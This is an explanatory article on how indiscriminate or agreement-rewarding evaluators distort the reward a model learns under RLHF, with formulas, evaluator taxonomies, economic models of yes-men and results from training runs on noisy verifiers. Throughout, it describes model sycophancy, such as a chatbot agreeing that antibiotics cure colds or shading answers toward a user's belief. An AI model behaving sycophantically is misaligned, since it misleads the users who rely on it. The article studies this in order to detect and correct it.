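# Yes-men evaluators: how indiscriminate and sycophantic feedback corrupts a learned goal, and how to detect it

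## How a system learns its goal from evaluators

Developers train many AI systems, especially chatbots, on judgments of the systems' answers. An evaluator is a person or model whose feedback developers use to train or judge a system, such as a paid annotator, a user clicking a thumbs-up button, or a second AI model. The evaluator scores an answer, approves it or picks it over another one, and training makes answers of the favoured kind more likely.

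Systems learn from evaluators' judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so what they learn depends on the quality of those judgments. Some evaluators are yes-men, who approve nearly everything. Others approve whatever agrees with an opinion already stated, whether or not it is true. How either kind affects a system depends on how training turns judgments into a goal.

### Reward and regret

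Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to get a higher numerical score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. At each moment, the thermostat takes an *action* by turning the heater on or off. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action given the current temperature, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". The *reward* is the score it receives afterwards, which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if it isn't. The thermostat switches at random at first, but over many rounds its policy shifts towards actions that have earned more reward.

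*Regret* is the total reward lost by not taking the best action each time. If the best actions would have kept the room warm for all 100 readings, and the thermostat kept it warm for only 70, its regret is 30.

In this version a thermometer supplies the reward. If an occupant with two buttons, "comfortable" and "uncomfortable", replaces the thermometer, there are two quantities instead of one. The *latent reward* is how good an action really is by the intended goal, here whether the room is within two degrees of 70. The *observed feedback* is the record of button presses, which is all the learner receives. An occupant who is polite or half asleep may press "comfortable" in a room at 60 degrees, and the training algorithm has no temperature reading to check that against. *Latent regret*, the latent reward lost by not taking the best action each time, can therefore grow even when every press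 is favourable.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the same scheme to language models. The situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every response it might give. Developers start from a model that can already follow instructions. The standard procedure then has four steps.

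1. The model produces two or more responses to each of a large set of prompts.
2. People read the responses and rate them or, more often, mark which of two is better.
3. Developers fit a *reward model* to these choices. It is usually a copy of the language model, altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response, and fitting adjusts it until preferred responses score higher than rejected ones.
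4. The language model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set this pattern, with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step, according to Lambert. The reward model, not a person, scores the responses in step 4. It extrapolates from the comparisons it was fitted to, so a habit of the annotators in step 2 can spread to every prompt in step 4. Developers can also replace the annotators in step 2 with an AI model to save money. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI one less than a cent.

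Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The training penalty for each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 and about 3.05 when it trails by 3, so most of the correction goes to pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

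The Bradley–Terry model predicts an annotator's choice using only the difference between the two responses' rewards. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101, and because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the data cannot settle which set of scores is right. The model therefore fixes rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes it as "invariant to shifts depending on the state only", where the state is the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this does no harm in the final step, because two reward functions that differ only by such constants lead to the same best policy. But it does limit what a comparison can convey, since an annotator who must pick one of two responses cannot record that both are bad.

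The same work by Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula and the annotators' choices.

Best-of-N selection is one of several ways to use a finished reward model, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The language model produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats N as a measure of optimisation pressure, since a larger N is more likely to include the rare responses that the reward model scores highest.

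When developers do retrain the language model, they usually add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the training objective subtracts a multiple of it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, an extra point of reward therefore multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7, whether or not the response deserved the point.

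Group-normalised advantages are one way to turn scores into updates. The model answers one prompt several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Responses with positive advantages become more likely, and those with negative advantages become less likely. Lambert points out that when nearly all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives the few exceptions more weight.

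### The assumption that feedback is true

These methods all recover whatever reward best explains the evaluators' choices. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a latent reward model, which developers cannot access, generates the preferences. Three years later, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) still defines its target as "the latent true reward function representing human preferences". In these works, "latent" means that the reward is hidden behind people's choices. This reward is different from the actual quality of a response, so a model can fit it perfectly and still misjudge quality. For example, if annotators reliably prefer confident errors, a reward model that fits their choices well will score those errors highly.

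Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, call the missing link "Dogma 4". The number continues a list by Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, who objected to the field's focus on environments over agents, to its treatment of learning as finding the solution to a task, and, more mildly, to the idea that maximising a reward can express every goal. (Ghasemi and Crowley give a different list, which shares only the last item.)

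The paper states the dogma in two ways, one more plausible than the other. In the strict version, feedback is "an exogenous, immutable ground truth provided by the environment", so observed feedback exactly equals latent reward. Hardly anyone who works on RLHF can believe this, because under the Bradley–Terry formula people pick the lower-reward response 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1. In the looser version, human feedback, "while noisy, remains a fundamentally truthful signal". The standard pipeline does make this assumption, which allows that errors may be frequent but holds that they average out.

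Earlier methods made such commitments explicit. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, surveyed systems that learned from a human trainer's reactions before language models took over the field. One, called Advise, assumed that the trainer's "right" or "wrong" was correct with a fixed probability $C$. If an action had collected $\Delta$ more "right" than "wrong" labels, Advise put the probability that it was the correct action at

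$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$, a surplus of three labels already gives 98% confidence. The calculation gives the same figure when those labels come from a trainer who has a fixed misconception about the action and mislabels it every time. Two other systems, TAMER and COACH, interpreted the same signal differently. TAMER treated it as a reward, while COACH treated it as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour, so that praise should fade as the agent improves. In tests with simulated trainers, MacGlashan and colleagues found that convergence depended critically on whether such algorithms received the kind of feedback they assumed. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to control the feedback carefully.

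Ghasemi and Crowley separate the two ways in which feedback can go wrong. They write the score that evaluator $m$ gives to an action as

$$r^{(m)} = R^{*} + b_m + \epsilon,$$

where $R^{*}$ is the latent reward, $\epsilon$ is random noise with an average of zero, and $b_m$ is a systematic bias that may depend on the situation and the action.

Suppose a user states something false, and the model can either correct it or agree. Let the correction have a latent reward of 1.0 and the agreement 0.4. Each rating carries a random error with a standard deviation of 1, which is larger than the gap of 0.6 between the answers, so individual ratings are poor guides. In one case that is the only problem. In the other, raters also add 0.8 to the answer that agrees, which lifts its average score to 1.2. The learner averages the ratings for each answer and picks the higher average. Assuming normally distributed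 errors, it picks the wrong answer this often:

| Ratings per answer | Noise only | Noise and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 56% |
| 10 | 9% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 92% |

More data removes the noise but makes the bias worse, because the average ratings settle more firmly on 1.2 for agreement and 1.0 for correction. Each time the learner then agrees with the false statement, it loses 0.6 of latent reward. After a thousand such answers, its latent regret is 600, while its ratings total about 200 more than corrections would have received. Ghasemi and Crowley use the term "objective decoupling" for a lasting separation of this kind between what the learner optimises and the latent reward.

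The bias does damage because it raises the score of only one answer. If the raters had added 0.8 to both, the gap would have stayed at 0.6 and the noise-only column would apply.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI-generated preference data as low-noise and high-bias. If so, collecting more judgments helps much more with human annotators than with an AI judge. But Lambert also lists sycophancy among the biases that human labellers can bring to the data, and says developers often don't think to cover such issues in the criteria they give labellers. Human preference data may therefore have low bias on average and still be biased toward agreement.

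### Sycophantic models and sycophantic evaluators

The literature describes both models and evaluators as "sycophantic". Shapira and colleagues use the term for a model's tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when that conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. They measure it as the rate at which a model endorses the user's view on prompts where the view is false. They treat bias among the people who label the data as a separate quantity and a possible cause of the model's sycophancy.

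Ghasemi and Crowley use "sycophantic" to describe evaluators who reward actions that confirm what the learning system already favours, regardless of the latent reward. The word is also used for models that flatter users, but here the evaluator flatters the system being trained.

A model's sycophancy and an evaluator's preference for agreement can each occur without the other. If a user insists that antibiotics cure colds and a chatbot agrees, the chatbot is sycophantic, but a careful annotator will mark the answer down. Another annotator might mark it up for agreeing, even if the chatbot rarely gives such answers. It is clearer to keep "sycophancy" for the model's behaviour and to call the second annotator an agreement-rewarding evaluator. A yes-man is different again, because a yes-man would also have approved an answer that corrected the user.

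## What makes an evaluator a yes-man

A yes-man is easiest to define exactly when the evaluator either approves or rejects each action, and each action is either good or bad according to the latent reward.

### Approval that does not depend on quality

Two rates describe such an evaluator. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good actions that the evaluator approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad actions that the evaluator approves. Youden's index is the difference between them:

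$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

The statistician W. J. Youden proposed the index in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whatever scores a language model's answers during training, including unit tests, human labels and AI judges. A perfect checker has a J of 1, a checker no better than chance has a J of 0, and a checker with a negative J is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. In the paper's analysis, training improves the model when J is positive and makes it worse when J is negative.

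Three statements are true of a yes-man, and each implies the other two as long as both good and bad actions occur:

- The chance of approval does not depend on whether the action is good.
- The true and false positive rates are equal, so J = 0.
- The covariance between verdict and truth is zero.

The second statement is the first in symbols. The third takes a short calculation. Let $Q$ be 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one, let $V$ be 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and let $g$ be the share of actions that are good. Then

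$$\mathrm{Cov}(V,Q) = E[VQ] - E[V]\,E[Q] = g\,\mathrm{TPR} - g\big(g\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-g)\,\mathrm{FPR}\big) = g(1-g)\,J.$$

The factor $g(1-g)$ is positive whenever there are both good and bad actions, so the covariance is zero exactly when J is.

The same three statements hold for an evaluator who rejects everything and for one who tosses a coin. A yes-man differs from these two in having both approval rates close to 1. Few real evaluators will have exactly equal rates, but one who approves 99% of good actions and 97% of bad ones, which gives a J of 0.02, is a yes-man for practical purposes.

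The rates in the following table are invented for illustration, and the last two columns assume that half of all actions are good.

| Evaluator | Approves good actions | Approves bad actions | J | Good among approved | Bad among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 95% | 95% |
| Noisy | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 70% | 70% |
| Lenient but informative | 100% | 60% | 0.40 | 63% | 100% |
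| Yes-man | 98% | 98% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Inverted | 10% | 90% | −0.80 | 10% | 10% |

Half of all the actions are good, and so are half of the ones the yes-man approves, so its approval doesn't help identify good actions. Its rare rejections don't help either, because they fall on good and bad actions equally often.

The lenient evaluator never rejects a good action, so every rejection identifies a bad one. It can look like a yes-man to anyone who counts only approvals, because it approves 80% of all actions. The noisy evaluator has the same J, but it approves some bad actions and rejects some good ones.

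Reversing every verdict of the inverted evaluator gives a J of 0.80, so the evaluator is useful to anyone who knows it is inverted. But if the yes-man's verdicts are reversed, the result is an evaluator that rejects 98% of everything, and its J is still 0.

How much a high approval rate reveals depends on how much bad work there was to reject. If an evaluator approves a share $A$ of all actions, the definitions above imply that

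$$J \le \frac{1-A}{1-g}.$$

An evaluator who approves 98% of actions cannot have a J above 0.04 when half of the actions are good. When 97% are good, J can be 0.67, because the evaluator may have approved all the good actions and only a third of the bad ones.

### What the bias depends on

Many evaluators give scores instead of verdicts. Ghasemi and Crowley's decomposition can describe these scores as the sum of the latent reward, a bias and noise. The kinds of unreliable evaluator differ in what the bias depends on.

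On a scale from 0 to 1, a yes-man who gives every action 1.0 has a bias of $1 - R^*$, where $R^*$ is the latent reward. This bias is zero for a perfect action, 0.6 for an action worth 0.4 and 1.0 for a worthless one, so it exactly cancels the differences in latent reward. An evaluator who adds the same amount to every score preserves these differences, but a ceiling on the scale can make that evaluator a yes-man too. If scores stop at 1.0, an evaluator who adds 0.6 to every score gives the top score to actions worth 0.4 and 1.0 alike.

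When feedback is a graded score, zero covariance no longer guarantees that the score is independent of quality. Suppose actions worth 0, 0.5 and 1 are equally common, and an evaluator scores them 0, 1 and 0. The covariance is zero, yet the score depends on quality. The definition of a yes-man should therefore require independence for graded feedback.

The next table shows the average score each kind of evaluator would award in the earlier example of a user who states something false. Correcting the user has a latent reward of 1.0, and agreeing has 0.4. The bias sizes are illustrative.

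| Evaluator | Bias | Score for correcting | Score for agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Yes-man | $1 - R^*$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Agreement-rewarding | 0.8 if the answer agrees with the user | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Learner-confirming, when the learner agrees 90% of the time | the learner's probability of giving the answer | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Learner-confirming, when the learner agrees 10% of the time | the learner's probability of giving the answer | 1.9 | 0.5 |
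| Adversary | $-2R^*$ | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Contextual liar, on a truthful topic | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Contextual liar, on any other topic | $1 - 2R^*$ | 0.0 | 0.6 |

An *agreement-rewarding* evaluator favors answers that agree with a view somebody has stated. Whether this misleads a learner depends on whether the view is true. Say the evaluator approves 95% of answers that agree with the user and 30% of answers that contradict the user. J is 0.65 when the user is right, because the agreeing answers are then the good ones, and −0.65 when the user is wrong. If users are right half the time, and answers agree with them half the time, the overall J is 0, the same as a yes-man's. Splitting the prompts by whether the user was right distinguishes the two evaluators, because a yes-man's J stays near zero in both groups.

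A *learner-confirming* evaluator favours whatever the learner, the system in training, already tends to do. It can do this without knowing what the user thinks. Because its bias shifts with the learner's policy, the same answer can score high one month and low another. In the table, agreement scores higher than correction only once the learner already agrees with false statements more than 80% of the time.

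Ghasemi and Crowley give the *adversary* a bias of $-C \cdot R^*$, where the constant $C$ sets the strength of the bias. The average feedback is then $(1-C)R^*$, so the adversary's effect depends more on $C$ than on its label. When $C$ is below 1, the adversary shrinks the differences between actions but still ranks them correctly. When $C$ is exactly 1, every action averages zero, and the adversary is as uninformative as a yes-man, though its feedback is at the bottom of the scale. When $C$ is above 1, the ranking reverses, and this is the only range that fits the definition of an inverted evaluator.

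A *contextual liar* has a bias that depends on the situation. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) calls this the "Jekyll & Hyde" problem and describes an evaluator who is honest about arithmetic but sides with the user on politics. In the paper's simulation, contextual liars are truthful in half of the possible situations and invert the reward in the other half. The table's entry assumes that inverting means reporting $1 - R^*$. With a J of 0.9 in one half and −0.9 in the other, a contextual liar can also have an overall J of zero. Any method that gives each evaluator a single trust score will then treat it like a yes-man and discard feedback that was sound half the time.

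These categories overlap. The evaluator who sides with users on politics is a contextual liar and, on that topic, also rewards agreement. The yes-man differs from the others because he is almost certain to approve regardless of the user's view, the learner's habits or the topic, and J is close to zero within each kind of situation as well as overall.

### Two uses of "sycophantic"

Ghasemi and Crowley use the word "sycophantic" for different evaluators in two 2026 papers. In the February paper, they mean the learner-confirming evaluator. In the March paper, they simulate ten evaluators, including five "sycophants", which they also call "yes-men", who ignore the situation and report a reward of about 1.0 for every action.

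The March paper uses "sycophancy" in two further senses. Its introduction describes sycophancy as agreeing with the user's stated beliefs, and its formal definition ties a sycophantic bias to the prevailing consensus among evaluators. The February paper's first experiment doesn't quite follow its own definition either. A simulated agent moves around a grid, and the "sycophants" report +10 for a candy square whose true value is −0.1, and −1 for a lava square whose true value is −50. Their errors depend on the square, regardless of what the agent prefers, and they still rank lava below candy.

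A finding about "sycophantic evaluators" in one of these settings therefore may not carry over to another. Feedback from the March sycophants gives a learner no reason to prefer any action, while feedback from the February ones strongly favors choosing candy.

### The yes-man in economics

In an older use of "yes man" in economics, the yes-man is the person being evaluated rather than the evaluator. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers firms that reward workers based on a supervisor's subjective judgment of their performance. Workers then have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion. This is true even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery, because the incentive follows from the firm's need to get workers to make an effort.

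*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lays out the basic model. A boss wants to know a number $X$, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can work to get a noisy signal $S$ of $X$, and harder work makes the signal less noisy. The boss has a noisier estimate, $B$. If nobody will learn more about $X$, the boss can judge the employee's effort only by how close the employee's report is to $B$. This works well until the employee can learn about $B$ directly.

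Suppose the employee's own work points to 10, with an error variance of 1, and the boss's estimate has an error variance of 4. Without other information, 10 is the employee's best guess at both the truth and the boss's estimate, so the employee has no reason to misreport. Now the employee hears a rumour that the boss favours 6, and the rumour measures the boss's estimate with an error variance of 5. The rumour is weak evidence about the design, so the best estimate of $X$ falls only to 9.6. But it is much better evidence about the boss's estimate, so the best guess at $B$ falls to 8, which is what an employee whose pay depends on matching the boss reports.

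Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive contracts to keep its workers honest, and that conformity is likely to make decision-making more centralised. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both effort and truthful reports. If they are right, whether subjective evaluation produces yes-men depends on how the reward is designed.

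*Why Yes Men* raises a different objection to the model, which implies that a boss should hide any opinion until the last possible moment, since revealing it destroys the employee's reason to work. Real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests they do this to signal dominance, or because their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Closer supervision of bosses may therefore not help. *Favoritism in Organizations*, by Prendergast and Topel, lists the creation of yes-men among the problems of monitoring supervisors' decisions directly.

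Some field evidence suggests that workers respond to whoever judges them. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* reports a randomised experiment in which Chinese local civil servants shifted effort towards tasks that were more important and more visible to their evaluator. This behaviour is broader than repeating the evaluator's opinion, but the incentive is the same.

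Prendergast's yes-man is the worker being evaluated, which in AI training is the model. The older sense therefore describes a sycophantic model, whereas a yes-man evaluator is like a boss who gives everyone full marks. An employee of such a boss would have no reason to find out what the boss thinks, or to do any work on $X$.

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, link sycophancy to Prendergast's work and define it in similar terms. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior belief than the model's best estimate is. If the user expects 0 and the model's best estimate is 4, an answer of 3 is sycophantic and an answer of 5 is an exaggeration.

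They then show that sycophancy can be a company's best policy even when nobody rewards agreement. In their model, a company's AI is less reliable on the user's topic than the company advertises, and the company wants it to look as reliable as advertised. If users check every answer equally often, the best policy is to exaggerate how far answers depart from what the user expects, because a more reliable model's answers would depart further. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the best policy moves at least some answers towards the user's belief, where they are checked less. This result is theoretical and takes users' checking habits as given, but it means that a model's sycophancy doesn't prove that its evaluators rewarded agreement.

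Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, set three conditions for calling a model's response sycophantic. The user has to give a cue, such as a belief or a leading question. The response has to shift towards that cue, and the shift has to compromise what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a false premise uncorrected. Under this definition, a warm response to a correct user isn't sycophantic. A yes-man evaluator's approval doesn't meet the condition about a cue, because the evaluator would have approved without one.

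### Hard cases

If an evaluator has seen 200 answers, all of them good, and approved every one, they could be a yes-man or a careful evaluator. The difference is what they would do with a bad answer, which this record doesn't show. The false positive rate is undefined because there were no bad answers to approve, and the covariance is zero only because $g(1-g)$ is zero. The framework in the March paper by Ghasemi and Crowley has the same limitation. It counts an evaluator as reliable in a situation if the bias is small for every available action, so a yes-man counts as reliable wherever all the actions are nearly perfect.

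Two hundred approvals of bad answers would be far more revealing. The false positive rate would be 100%, and since the true positive rate cannot be higher than that, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) could not be above zero. Testing whether an evaluator is a yes-man therefore requires some work that the tester already knows is bad.

In a comparison, an evaluator has to pick the better of two answers and cannot approve both, so a yes-man must decide on some other ground. One who always picks the answer shown first still fits the definition, with "the first answer is better" as the verdict. The evaluator gives that verdict whether or not it is true, so J = 0. A yes-man who tosses a coin also has a J of 0, but no longer says yes to nearly everything. In comparisons, a yes-man may therefore be indistinguishable from any other uninformative evaluator.

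Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, handle comparisons by adding one number per evaluator to the Bradley–Terry model. Evaluator $k$ prefers option $i$ to option $j$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R_i - R_j)\big),$$

where $R$ is the learned reward and $\alpha_k$ is a signed trust value. An evaluator with $\alpha_k = 1$ follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, one with $\alpha_k = 0$ picks either option half the time, and one with $\alpha_k = -1$ picks the worse option as often as the first picks the better one. Positive trust marks a reliable evaluator, trust near zero an uninformative one and negative trust an inverted one. An evaluator who always picks the first answer also ends up near zero, provided that the order of the answers has nothing to do with their quality.

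The trust value measures agreement with the reward that the system has learned so far, which may not be the latent reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the choices alone can't distinguish reliable evaluators from inverted ones. Hosseini and colleagues distinguish them by assuming that the reliable evaluators are the majority. An evaluator with zero trust stays at zero under the reversal.

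Asking for comparisons does nothing to neutralise an agreement-rewarding evaluator, who can pick the agreeing answer every time.

Finally, some evaluators are lenient but still rank correctly. A teacher may write "excellent" on every essay and still know which one is best. Suppose such an evaluator gives scores of $0.9 + 0.1R^*$, so the correction from the earlier example gets 1.00 and the agreement gets 0.94. The bias is nine-tenths of a yes-man's, but the scores have positive covariance with the latent reward and put the two answers in the right order.

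Whether this evaluator counts as a yes-man depends on what the developer records. A thumbs-up button records approval for both answers, and a five-star scale with whole stars records five for both, so neither shows a difference. A scale from 0 to 10 in whole numbers records 10 and 9, and a direct comparison recovers the correct order. The label therefore applies to an evaluator together with the question it is asked.

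Even when the scale is fine enough, learning from such compressed scores takes many more ratings. The gap between the two answers has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.06. If the random error in each rating stays the same, a learner needs a hundred times as many ratings to tell the answers apart equally well, for example a thousand per answer instead of ten.

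## When approving everything distorts what is learned

Adding the same reward to every action leaves the best action unchanged. In the earlier example, if both answers get an equal bonus, correcting the user's false statement still scores 0.6 higher than agreeing with it. A pure yes-man, who gives both answers the top score, teaches the learner nothing but doesn't steer it towards the wrong answer.

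The same holds for algorithms that adjust a model's probabilities. They push up the log-probability of each action in proportion to its reward. If every action $a$ earns the same reward $c$, the average adjustment to the model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a) \;=\; c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a) \;=\; c\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0.$$

A model can't make every action more likely at once, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) use a more general version in which the constant may differ between situations. With it, they prove that their algorithm can learn from trainers who score each action relative to the agent's recent behaviour.

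On average, approving everything doesn't push the policy in any direction. But in a single update, an algorithm that treats every approval as a reason to repeat an action will favour whatever the model happened to do, and over many updates the policy can wander. Group-normalised advantages prevent this when all the scores are equal, because every advantage is then zero. They don't prevent it if the evaluator occasionally rejects an answer. When one answer in a group of eight is rejected, its advantage is −2.65 and the others get +0.38, even if the rejected answer was the best of the eight.

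The constant cancels only when every option receives it and the choice depends on the difference between options. Many real uses of feedback don't meet both conditions. Even when they do, yes-men dilute the judgments of better evaluators.

### How much yes-men slow learning

Suppose a share $w$ of evaluators are yes-men, who score every action 1, and the rest are truthful. The average score of an action worth $R^*$ is then $(1-w)R^* + w$. The ranking of actions stays the same, but every gap between scores is multiplied by $1-w$. With four yes-men to each truthful evaluator, the correction averages 1.00 and the agreement 0.88, so a gap of 0.6 shrinks to 0.12.

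For evaluators who approve or reject, Rad and colleagues work out what this does to the speed of training with group-normalised advantages. Let $q$ be the share of all answers that get approval. The standard deviation of the verdicts is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. A good answer's average advantage is $(\mathrm{TPR}-q)/\sigma$ and a bad answer's is $(\mathrm{FPR}-q)/\sigma$. Subtracting one from the other gives

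$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

If $p$ is the model's probability of giving a bad answer and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then for large groups and small steps

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ is zero when the model gives only good answers or only bad ones, because there is nothing to compare. The other factors on the right, apart from $J$, are positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether training helps or harms. When $J$ is 0, there is no systematic movement.

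Suppose a pool of evaluators is 80% yes-men and 20% perfect judges, one of them is drawn at random for each verdict, and half of the answers are bad. The pool approves every good answer and 80% of the bad ones, so $J = 0.2$. It approves 90% of answers overall, so $\sigma = 0.3$ and $J/\sigma$ is about 0.67. With perfect judges alone, $J = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and the ratio is 2, so the yes-men cut the speed of learning to a third.

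Rad and colleagues also offer a simpler rule in which halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of steps, so the pool should be five times slower. But this rule leaves out $\sigma$. When rejections become rare, $\sigma$ falls, so each rejection counts for more.

Real groups are small, which slows learning further. The pool approves all eight answers in a group 43% of the time ($0.9^8$), and the model learns nothing from such a group because every advantage is zero. With perfect judges, all eight answers get the same verdict in fewer than 1% of groups. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, learning runs at about a quarter of the clean speed instead of a third. More groups are wasted as the model improves. Once only a tenth of its answers are bad, the pool approves every answer in 85% of groups, compared with 43% for perfect judges.

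Rad and colleagues summarise their analysis as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise delays the result without changing it as long as $J$ is positive. That conclusion assumes that training runs for long enough and that nothing else, such as a KL penalty, acts on the model. Suppose careful annotators pick the better of two responses 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 3. If four in five annotators choose at random instead, the better response wins 59% of comparisons, and the fitted lead falls to about 0.37. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy multiplies the better response's odds by 20 in the first case and by 1.4 in the second. More comparisons from the same pool won't close that gap, but a developer who knew what share of annotators chose at random could lower $\beta$ to compensate.

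When yes-men dilute the preference of truthful evaluators, an automatic penalty can make the learner choose the wrong answer. Suppose correcting the user takes more words than agreeing, and a length penalty lowers the correction's score by 0.2. Truthful evaluators rate the correction 0.6 higher, so with only them it stays 0.4 ahead after the penalty. Now add four yes-men for each truthful evaluator. They rate both answers equally, so the average lead shrinks to 0.12, and the penalty puts the correction 0.08 behind. The learner then agrees with a false statement, although no evaluator preferred that answer.

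### What happened in training runs

Rad and colleagues tested their formula by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, treated unit test results as the truth, and flipped those results at chosen rates. The model wrote eight programs for each problem. They trained it on the data twice with no KL penalty and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

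| Approves correct programs | Approves wrong programs | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The fourth row is what a pool of 70% yes-men and 30% perfect judges would produce. Training on it gained 1.8 points, compared with 8.0 for training on clean verdicts. Training with an overly strict checker that had the same $J$ gained 3.2.

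Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their long-run analysis, but that analysis seems to favour the lenient checker. In it, the error eventually falls as $1/t^2$ for a checker that never rejects good work and only as $1/t$ for one that sometimes does. The difference more likely comes from $\sigma$ at the start of training. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the lenient checker approves 74% of programs and the strict one 4%. This makes $\sigma$ 0.44 for the lenient checker and 0.19 for the strict one, so the strict checker has the larger $J/\sigma$. If this is right, yes-men do the most relative damage early in training, when most answers are still bad.

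The collapse in the last row is surprisingly steep for a $J$ of only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer programs, which hit the length limit and score zero even when they might have been correct. This would make the real $J$ lower than intended. Two passes through the data are also too few to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

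Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found smaller losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained the larger Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and, with a set probability, reversed the test results for all the programs in a group at once. Reversing 20% of groups gives a $J$ of 0.6, and the model's late validation score stayed within 1 point of the 89 it reached without reversals. At 30%, the score was 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The differences at 20% and 30% are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

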